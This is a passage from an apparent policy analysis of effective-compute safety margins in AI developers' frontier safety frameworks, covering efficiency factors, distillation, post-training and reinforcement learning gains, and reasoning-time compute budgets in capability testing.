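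The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2x. Under a safety framework, developers compare a new model with a recent baseline that probably has a similar architecture, so a rate measured from the methods of 2012 may be of little use for estimating the efficiency gap between the two.

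### Factors from small models

If the old and new methods follow scaling curves with different exponents, an efficiency factor measured on small models will be wrong for a large one, because it changes with compute:

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/a_{\text{old}}} C^{\,a_{\text{new}}/a_{\text{old}}\,-\,1}$$

When the exponents are equal, the last term disappears and the factor is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 10 percent larger, the factor grows by about 3.2x between $10^{20}$ and $10^{25}$ operations. A developer that measured a 1.5x gain on small models at the lower scale would then have a real gain of 4.7x in the full-size model at the higher one. If raw compute were unchanged, the developer would record a 1.5x increase in effective compute and skip testing, even though the model had already passed a 4x margin.

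*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual model, in which one efficiency factor multiplies training compute, as misspecified. This matters less for routine improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the main improvements to the transformer since 2017, the scaling exponent hardly changed, so a factor measured on small models should carry over fairly well to larger ones for changes like those. Relying on such a factor is risky for a new architecture or a new way of dividing compute between model size and data.

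Small-scale tests can also overstate a gain. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. Multiplying separate gains together can overstate the total too. For the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the product of the separate gains was 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x.

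These overestimates don't reduce safety, since they only bring the next full test forward. To avoid underestimating the factor, a developer could measure it at several model sizes and check whether it rises with size. If it does, the developer should extrapolate it to the full-size model, with an allowance for error.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the small model's own training compute is no longer a reliable guide to its ability. An early example is DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Ho's article for Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the stronger model's contribution looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

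Ignoring the teacher does little harm if the developer has fully tested it and found it well below the threshold, but it is dangerous if nobody has tested the teacher. For example, a company might use an internal model with 10x the baseline's effective compute to train a small product with half the baseline's raw compute. An input-based estimate that ignored the teacher might put the product below 1x, even though its ability could be anywhere up to the teacher's.

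The developer could avoid this by assigning every student its teacher's effective compute. That would overrate many weak students and lead to some unnecessary tests. The rule would also be hard to apply when the teacher is another company's model, whose training compute is usually secret, or when the training data contain text from many models.

Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models shows how far apart the estimates can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute. The smaller model did better on most tests when it reasoned before answering, and the two performed very close to each other before post-training. The comparison does not separate distillation from other improvements, but the gain has the same effect on an effective-compute margin whatever its source.

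The newer model used 0.1x the raw compute of the larger model, which is the baseline. An input-based estimate, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, raises that to 0.2x. A performance-based estimate comparing the two pretrained models would be about 1x, at least five times either of the other figures. All three are well below a 4x margin, so the developer would skip full testing whichever it used. But if the larger model had already needed stronger safeguards, a developer using either of the first two figures would have judged the new model safely weaker and released it without those safeguards.

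### How far effective compute absorbs the gains

Effective compute was designed to account for better training methods. *The Closing Window* points out that a limit on raw compute has to come down as training becomes more efficient, or dangerous models will fall below it. A margin in effective compute doesn't need this adjustment, as long as the measurement accounts for the new methods.

GPT-5 illustrates the advantage of measuring effective compute rather than raw compute. OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so it would not have needed testing under a raw-compute margin. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At their average slope, this difference corresponds to a 28x increase in effective compute, far more than any margin a company has used. However, much of the gain came after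 pretraining, so a measurement of pretraining loss could have missed it.

Performance-based estimates also work fairly well when gains depend on scale. The developer measures the new model at full size, so it doesn't have to guess how an improvement carries over from small models. It still has to estimate how well the baseline's method would have performed with more compute, but for a 4x margin it only has to extrapolate to four times the baseline's compute.

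Improvements in architecture and optimisers are the easiest to account for. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture has little effect on the relationship between a model's losses on different texts, so a gain of this kind should be visible on almost any reasonable test set.

Gains from better data are much harder to measure, because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text. Patel and Han used benchmarks instead, and the multiple they got depends on which benchmarks they chose. In their experiments, data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same is true of frontier models, most of the recent progress in pretraining has come from better data, which a single effective-compute figure measures least reliably.

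## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tools added after pretraining

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built its SWE-1.6 model on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, SWE-1.5. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-1.6 scored 11 percent higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, before its training had finished. Cognition had improved its reinforcement learning and could now run about a hundred times as much of it. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, which measures performance straight after pretraining, SWE-1.6 has the same effective compute as SWE-1.5, so it would be exempt from testing under a margin of any size.

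Measuring more carefully during pretraining would not help, because improvements made after pretraining do not exist yet. Measuring the loss again afterwards would not help much either, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text. The model can get much better at long tasks while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

Pretraining loss is still a good guide to capability as long as the post-training stays the same. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave a small open model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The versions with lower loss earned more reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models of 50 million to 680 million parameters. A margin measured during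 pretraining therefore works best when post-training stays fixed, but all leading developers change theirs.

### What the calendar clauses stood for

Anthropic and Google both added a limit in months to cover this gap. Anthropic used time because it lacked a metric, but counting time assumes that every month brings the same amount of progress.

For some models, the clause was the only real limit. Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 4.1 from full testing, and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the model as an update with better reasoning and instruction-following. Post-training usually produces gains like these, and if it produced all of them here, the 4x condition could never have applied to Opus 4.1, however much the model improved.

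Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, not because post-training had slowed down. That is a good reason to test less often, but it doesn't show that six months of improvements are safe to leave untested. The same revision dropped the 6x safety buffer. According to the change log in Anthropic's version 2.2, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be.

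The 1.5x of room in the old buffer would have covered three months of post-training progress at a rate of up to about 5x a year. It would have covered six months only at a rate of up to 2.25x a year, which is lower than Anthropic's own estimate.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A rough version of the missing metric already existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out to compare post-training improvements that help with very different tasks. Anthropic's policy even links to their paper where it describes what the six-month clause covers. They express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in three steps:

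1. Measure how well a model trained with compute $C$ does without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it does with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well.

The gain is then $C'/C$. If a model with a web browser scores the same on a test as one trained with five times the compute but no browser, the browser's gain on that test is 5x.

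Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it, so that the ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, one team had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each maths problem, and fine-tuned a copy of it to pick the best one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26x. Fine-tuning the copy took about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original training, though each answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce.

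The survey covered tools, prompting, better fine-tuning data, ways to choose among several answers, and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work, for instance by running it as an agent. The table gives a selection.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20x on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
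| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | over 13x on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | over 9x on several benchmarks | none | 10x |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10x on coding | none | about 80x |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5x on science and technical subjects; over 67x on hard maths | 10% | unchanged |
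| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | over 3,900x on human preference; none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Every technique for which Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain was worth more than a 4x increase in training compute on at least one benchmark, and nearly all were worth more than 6x. A developer could therefore use up the whole effective-compute margin by adding one cheap technique to a model it had already tested.

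The individual estimates are uncertain. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best. If extra training barely helps on a test, even a modest improvement will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. By one method, cleaning the data and taking a vote among many answers improved results on a maths benchmark as much as using 1.2 million times the compute, a figure Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models. They expect diminishing returns when developers combine several techniques for the same task, so multiplying the gains would overstate the total.

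A safety margin also needs to cover only the improvements that testers did not already give the baseline model. If they let it use a browser and reason step by step, its results include those gains. But some of Anthropic's 2024 tests did not use step-by-step prompting or did not take the best of several answers. On some benchmarks, either technique could improve results by more than a 6x effective-compute buffer would cover.

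### The growth of reinforcement learning

Davidson and colleagues wrote before the biggest change in post-training, the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain using a curve fitted to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models. It estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

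Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Roughly half of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. Gains were largest in maths and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement.

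Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the models they came from. A measure of raw compute would therefore show an increase of at most 1.2x, and a measure of pretraining loss would show no change, even though the improvement on these tests was equivalent to about a 10x increase in compute.

Reinforcement learning was initially a small share of training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts it at under 1 percent of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both had first been trained on the outputs of other companies' reasoning models. The same article estimates about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a model comparable to o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75 percent for R1-Zero, a closely related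 model, based on 100,000 hours of chip time.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute then grew quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said it had used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Cursor later made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20x on an unchanged pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had, according to Digital Applied, a marketing firm's site.

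A fixed period between tests cannot adjust to changes like these. Anthropic's six-month clause took effect in October 2024, about a month after o1 appeared. A developer that tested its baseline that month and added reasoning training in November could have released the new model at any time before April without being required to test it fully. At the pace from o1 to o3, reinforcement learning compute would grow thirtyfold in six months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last only until reinforcement learning used as much compute as the rest of training, perhaps within a year, and then to slow to about 4x a year. A period short enough for 2025 might therefore be needlessly strict a few years later.

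Thorough testing of the baseline could make up for some of this if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Some researchers have argued that this is largely how reinforcement learning works. If so, testers could give the baseline many attempts at each task and see most of what later training would bring out. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, both the model's average score and its score with several attempts at each task rose, which suggests that it was learning to solve new problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise holds that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of reasoning.

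### What GPT-5 shows about training compute

GPT-5 is the best-known example of post-training outweighing pretraining. It very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had taken more than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and differs between benchmarks.

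OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because it faced strong competition and lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

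If Epoch AI's estimate is right, ranking two models from the same company by raw training compute can put them in the wrong order. But the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5's effective compute relative to GPT-4.5 depends on the definition. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, which includes post-training, GPT-5 has about 28x the effective compute of GPT-4.5. Under Anthropic's definition, the ratio could easily be below 1x. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.5. To settle the comparison, outsiders would need both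 models' pretraining losses and would have to decide what compute to count. For instance, if OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in the total.

The example also provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, since Epoch AI's comparison concerns useful work such as coding and search. The saving may not last either, because Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training would soon take almost as many resources as tripling the whole training budget. Raw compute would then reflect growth in post-training again, but pretraining loss still would not.

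### Improvement by others after release or theft

A developer knows what post-training it has done, but customers can fine-tune a model or build tools around it after release, and anyone who steals the weights can do anything the developer could. Anthropic's first policy therefore counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training could make it so for less than 1 percent of its total training cost. The company expected that someone could remove a model's safety training within that budget, so it did not treat a model's refusal to help with a weapon as evidence of safety.

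An allowance of 1 percent for later improvements was generous in 2023. Only three of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed needed more. According to Epoch AI, most developers then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a thief with 1 percent of the pretraining compute could have roughly repeated the developer's own post-training. But the allowance limited only the compute used for improvements, and the same 1 percent produces a larger gain as methods improve. Some companies also now use far more than 1 percent.

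Version 2.2 replaced the percentage with a standard based on what a moderately resourced group could do without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. This included changes that customers could make through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products and changes that thieves could make to a stolen model in the months after testing. Anthropic added that the effects of these changes were very difficult to estimate.

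The two Composer 2 models show how much an outside company can improve another developer's model. Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published. It continued the pretraining on a large collection of code, then applied reinforcement learning in copies of its own editor. Cursor reports that the resulting model, Composer 2, is comparable to the best systems on public coding benchmarks. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same published weights with more training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the successor ranked third on one index of coding agents and first on a hard software benchmark.

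Cursor is much better equipped than the moderately resourced group in Anthropic's policy, and it was building a commercial product. But the same steps would work with biology data, and Moonshot could not have tested for their effects by examining only Kimi K2.5 as released. Cursor also extended the pretraining, so even the part of effective compute that Anthropic's definition covers had changed since release.

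Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how people used their models and cut off risky improvements. This is possible when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, a test can still reveal a problem, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to include post-training in effective compute by comparing the finished model with the finished baseline on benchmarks. The developer would then need an allowance only for what others might add later, not for its own post-training. The main difficulty is that the result depends heavily on the task. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the same instruction training improved performance as much as a thousands-fold increase in compute on one measure, and not at all on others. A developer worried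 about CBRN-3 would need benchmarks that closely resemble weapons work, and would have to decide how long to let both models reason.

A standard multiplier for each technique would have to change with the size of the model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters learning mathematical reasoning, and finds that larger ones consistently learn more efficiently. A gain measured on a small model could therefore understate the gain on a frontier model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that the early part of a run predicts the rest well. But different methods plateau at different levels of performance. A developer can forecast how its current method will do with more compute, but that forecast is not an upper bound on what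 a better method could achieve.

Compute used for reinforcement learning is also hard to count. During this training the model makes many attempts at each task, and often another model grades them. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, attempts and grading made up 56.5 percent of a $2.6 million bill, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), so a developer that counted only the updates to the model would miss more than half of the cost. Chip hours are not a reliable substitute for counting operations, because chip utilization varies. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Even a perfect count would have put o1's compute only slightly above GPT-4o's.

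A developer could instead retest after every major training run, regardless of how much time has passed. This would have triggered new tests when reasoning models arrived, and Google's current framework already calls for a comparison with the last assessed version when a post-training run ends. This rule is harder to apply when training is almost continuous. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor has used customer feedback to produce a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, it would produce nearly 900 versions in six months. Each version changes very little, so the developer would have to compare new versions with the last one it tested in full, rather than with the previous version. Better prompts and tools involve no training run, so a time limit would still be useful for those.

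Since dropping the 4x rule, Anthropic has tested finished models directly and compared them with its most capable one. In 2026 it evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, and concluded that the model was no more capable in these areas than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. These tests capture the gains from the company's own post-training without converting them into compute. The results still need a safety margin for capabilities that customers or thieves might add afterwards.

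## Compute spent while the model reasons

Reasoning-time compute, also called inference compute or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses on a task after training. A user can get better results from the same, unmodified model that the developer tested by paying for more computation on each task. A measure of effective compute taken during pretraining does not include reasoning-time compute.

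### Ways to spend it

The simplest way to spend more compute while a model reasons is to let it work for longer. A reasoning model can think for longer, and an agent can spend hours running commands, reading the output and correcting its mistakes. When the record of this work grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, so one run can go on for tens of millions of tokens.

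A user can also run the model many times on the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time on every task would solve 87 percent of them within 100 attempts at each. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying this calculation to an average success rate gives too high a figure, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model succeeded 4 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average would still be 2 percent, but it would solve only 49 percent of the tasks within 100 attempts at each.

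Repeated attempts help only someone who can pick out a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack worked, but someone with 100 answers to a biology question has to choose the most common one, ask another model or try the answers out.

Teams of agents combine the two methods. One copy of a model divides up a task, others work on the parts at the same time, and some may check the results. A token limit on each agent doesn't limit the total number of tokens the team uses.

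### Capability as a curve over budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

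Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week of work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

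Even 100 million tokens may be too few to find a model's limit. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps at that budget, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the tokens ran out.

Results in subjects other than hacking are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models on five benchmarks in these subjects, first at the usual budget and then at a larger one.

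| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
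| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also barely rose with 600 times as many tokens, even though its usual budget was tiny. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the software showed the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not.

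How the user divides the token budget also affects the score. With the same total number of tokens, models solved 61 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions with ten short attempts per question and 42 percent with one long attempt. On FrontierMath the difference was only three points, and three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts. These figures count a question as solved if any attempt was correct, so they overstate the results for a user who can't tell which attempt is correct. The study also used one simple agent design, and McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

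### How budgets can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how compute spent while a model reasons affects a compute margin. A developer has tested baseline model A on a set of hacking tasks with 10 million tokens per task, and would treat a 25 percent success rate as crossing the threshold. It then trains B, a cheaper model with half A's effective compute.

| Tokens per task | Baseline A | New model B |
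|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 4% |
| 10 million | 20% | 15% |
| 100 million | 30% | 26% |

A beats B at every budget, as their effective compute would suggest. The developer clears A because it scored 20 percent in its test, then clears B because B is the weaker model. But a customer who runs B with 100 million tokens gets 26 percent, which is above both A's test score and the threshold. A reaches 30 percent at that budget. The developer ranked the models correctly but still cleared two that can cross the threshold, because it had tested the baseline, A, at only one budget.

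AISI's results include a real reversal of this kind, in which a weaker model with a large token budget outperformed the best models with a small one. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that each model completes 80 percent of the time. With 2.5 million tokens, the weaker model, also a recent one, managed tasks of about 40 minutes, and the best models managed about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the weaker model managed about 4 hours and the best models about 14 hours.

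In both cases, using 20 times as many tokens multiplied the task length by six or seven. Based on the two slopes given earlier for task length and training, that gain is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by between 17 and 70. The conversion is rough because those slopes come mostly from software tasks and a 50 percent success rate. Even the low end is almost three times the largest margin any company has used.

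### Exchange rates with training compute

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson, of Epoch AI, measured the trade-off between training compute and reasoning-time compute for five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning and tree search. Each technique could typically reduce training compute about tenfold if reasoning-time compute rose somewhat more than tenfold, or the reverse. AlphaCode, a program-writing system, would need about 30 times as much reasoning-time compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. They thought that where a user can check answers easily and failures do little harm, a millionfold increase in reasoning-time compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. They expected few valuable tasks to meet these conditions, but hacking was one of their examples.

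Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on these estimates and adds that a developer can combine techniques. A small model with extra training data and some reasoning techniques may match a larger one while using less compute per task.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared a small model with one about 14 times as large on maths questions, holding total compute equal. The larger model costs more to train and more to run, and the small model can spend the difference on reasoning. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters, the small one can multiply its reasoning-time compute by

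$$M + 3(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{use}}}$$

where $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the number of tokens in the training data and $D_{\text{use}}$ is the number the model will generate in use. For $M = 14$, the multiple is about 16 for the most heavily used model they considered and about 260 for the least used.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when use was light, while the larger one did better on the hardest questions or when use was heavy. Someone with a single target is an extreme case of light use, so under the formula that person can use an enormous amount of reasoning. But the extra reasoning helped only a little on questions well beyond the small model's ability.

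*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public test results to estimate how many more tokens a model needs to match the score of one trained with more compute. To score 70 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,000. Models with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, though the article reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The increase in compute is probably smaller than the increase in tokens, because models with less training tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

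The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on a benchmark of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents.

Roberts and colleagues found a problem for any margin that relies on pretraining loss. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and worked out the best way to allocate training compute when every model gets the same compute at use. Under that condition, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten attempts for each one the larger model makes. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla recommendation. They trained some models this way and confirmed the advantage.

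For the same training compute, such a model has a higher loss than a Chinchilla-style one, so a developer that measured loss would assign it less effective compute. But it solves more tasks at an equal budget. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

### The argument against training-compute rules

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord describes a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that uses 10,000 times more compute when it runs and performs like one trained with $10^{27}$. The first model is below the legal thresholds for training compute in Europe and California, and the second is above both. Ord expects people to do this at first for a few important tasks,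 where they could afford even 100,000 times as much compute. One example is a thief who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon and doesn't need to run the model at scale. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, also argues that reasoning-time compute exposes the limits of governance centred on training.

Ruiloba Portilla replies that the gains run out. In every release period, scores levelled off after some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with any given number of tokens. At the exchange rate in Ruiloba Portilla's data, Ord's thousandfold jump would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens, which is close to Ord's figure. The two disagree more about whether a model can keep improving over that range. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but notes that companies keep finding ways to raise it. Ruiloba Portilla likewise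 finds that the useful number of tokens has generally grown over time, and did not study repeated attempts, which might increase that number further.

More reasoning doesn't make all models equal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Ord also wants to keep compute thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training.

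Effective-compute margins are less exposed to Ord's argument than fixed limits are, because a margin compares two models. If extra reasoning helped both equally, the gap between them would stay the same, and the developer would only have to test the baseline at a large enough budget. But AISI and McFadyen et al. both found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a new model that looks slightly better than the baseline in a short test may be much better in a long one.

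### Whether cost limits attackers

A defender of the margin can answer that few attackers can spend 10,000 times the normal amount on tokens, and that a developer can test the baseline with more tokens than any realistic attacker could buy.

For hacking, the prices are too low to be very reassuring. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI's hacking suite in the study by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 tasks, each attempted five times. At $10 an attempt, the suite costs about $3,600 per model, or $50 per task.

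An attacker with the same $3,600 and only one target can afford 355 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the tester's five attempts would all fail 98 percent of the time, while the attacker would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. To match that attacker on every task, the tester would have to spend about $250,000.

The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates the decline at a median of 73x a year, or 27x on a weighted average that excludes one outlying score level. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate with a median of 50x and a range of 9x to 900x. At 27x to 73x a year, a fixed sum buys five to nine times as much after six months, the longest that Anthropic's old rule let post-training improvements go untested. Ord cites evidence that ten times the reasoning-time compute is worth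 3x to 10x in pretraining. On that basis, six months of falling prices would be worth 2x to 9x in effective compute.

These estimates overstate how quickly any one model, such as an old baseline, gets cheaper to run. They follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and part of the fall in price comes from new models that are smaller or need fewer tokens. Supply is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6x.

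But attackers are limited by more than money. Hundreds of failed attempts on a real company might alert its staff, whereas AISI's early simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so repeated attempts can be slow even when tokens are cheap. The reply based on cost is therefore stronger for CBRN-3 than for a threshold about hacking.

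### What a sound comparison needs

Developers should compare the two models across a wide range of matched budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Matching token counts works poorly if one model is much smaller, because its tokens cost less. For misuse, it makes more sense to spend the same amount of money on each model and let testers divide it between long runs and repeated attempts.

A matched budget can still be too small. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits one series of tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Such a limit is suitable for tracking trends, but a developer arguing that a model lacks a capability needs a limit based on what an attacker could spend.

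Company policies don't specify that amount. Google promises "appropriate" inference compute in its tests but gives no figure in that passage, and it warns that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy referred to a moderately resourced group. A developer could translate that into a budget, such as $100,000 for a single target, and raise it to allow for falling prices before the next test.

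Few developers could spend that much on every task, so they would have to extrapolate. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens kept adding the same number of percentage points, the model would reach 50 percent at about 650 million tokens. At AISI's highest cost per run, that is less than $800 per attempt, which a moderately resourced group could easily afford.

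Extrapolation can overestimate performance if the curve flattens, as it did on HealthBench, or underestimate it if the curve jumps when the budget first becomes large enough for a whole task. On The Last Ones, a tester who counted only completed attacks would have seen none at budgets up to 30 million tokens. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. It is also working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. Below that budget, a developer's test result is only a lower bound on what the baseline can do.

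## The evaluations behind the baseline model

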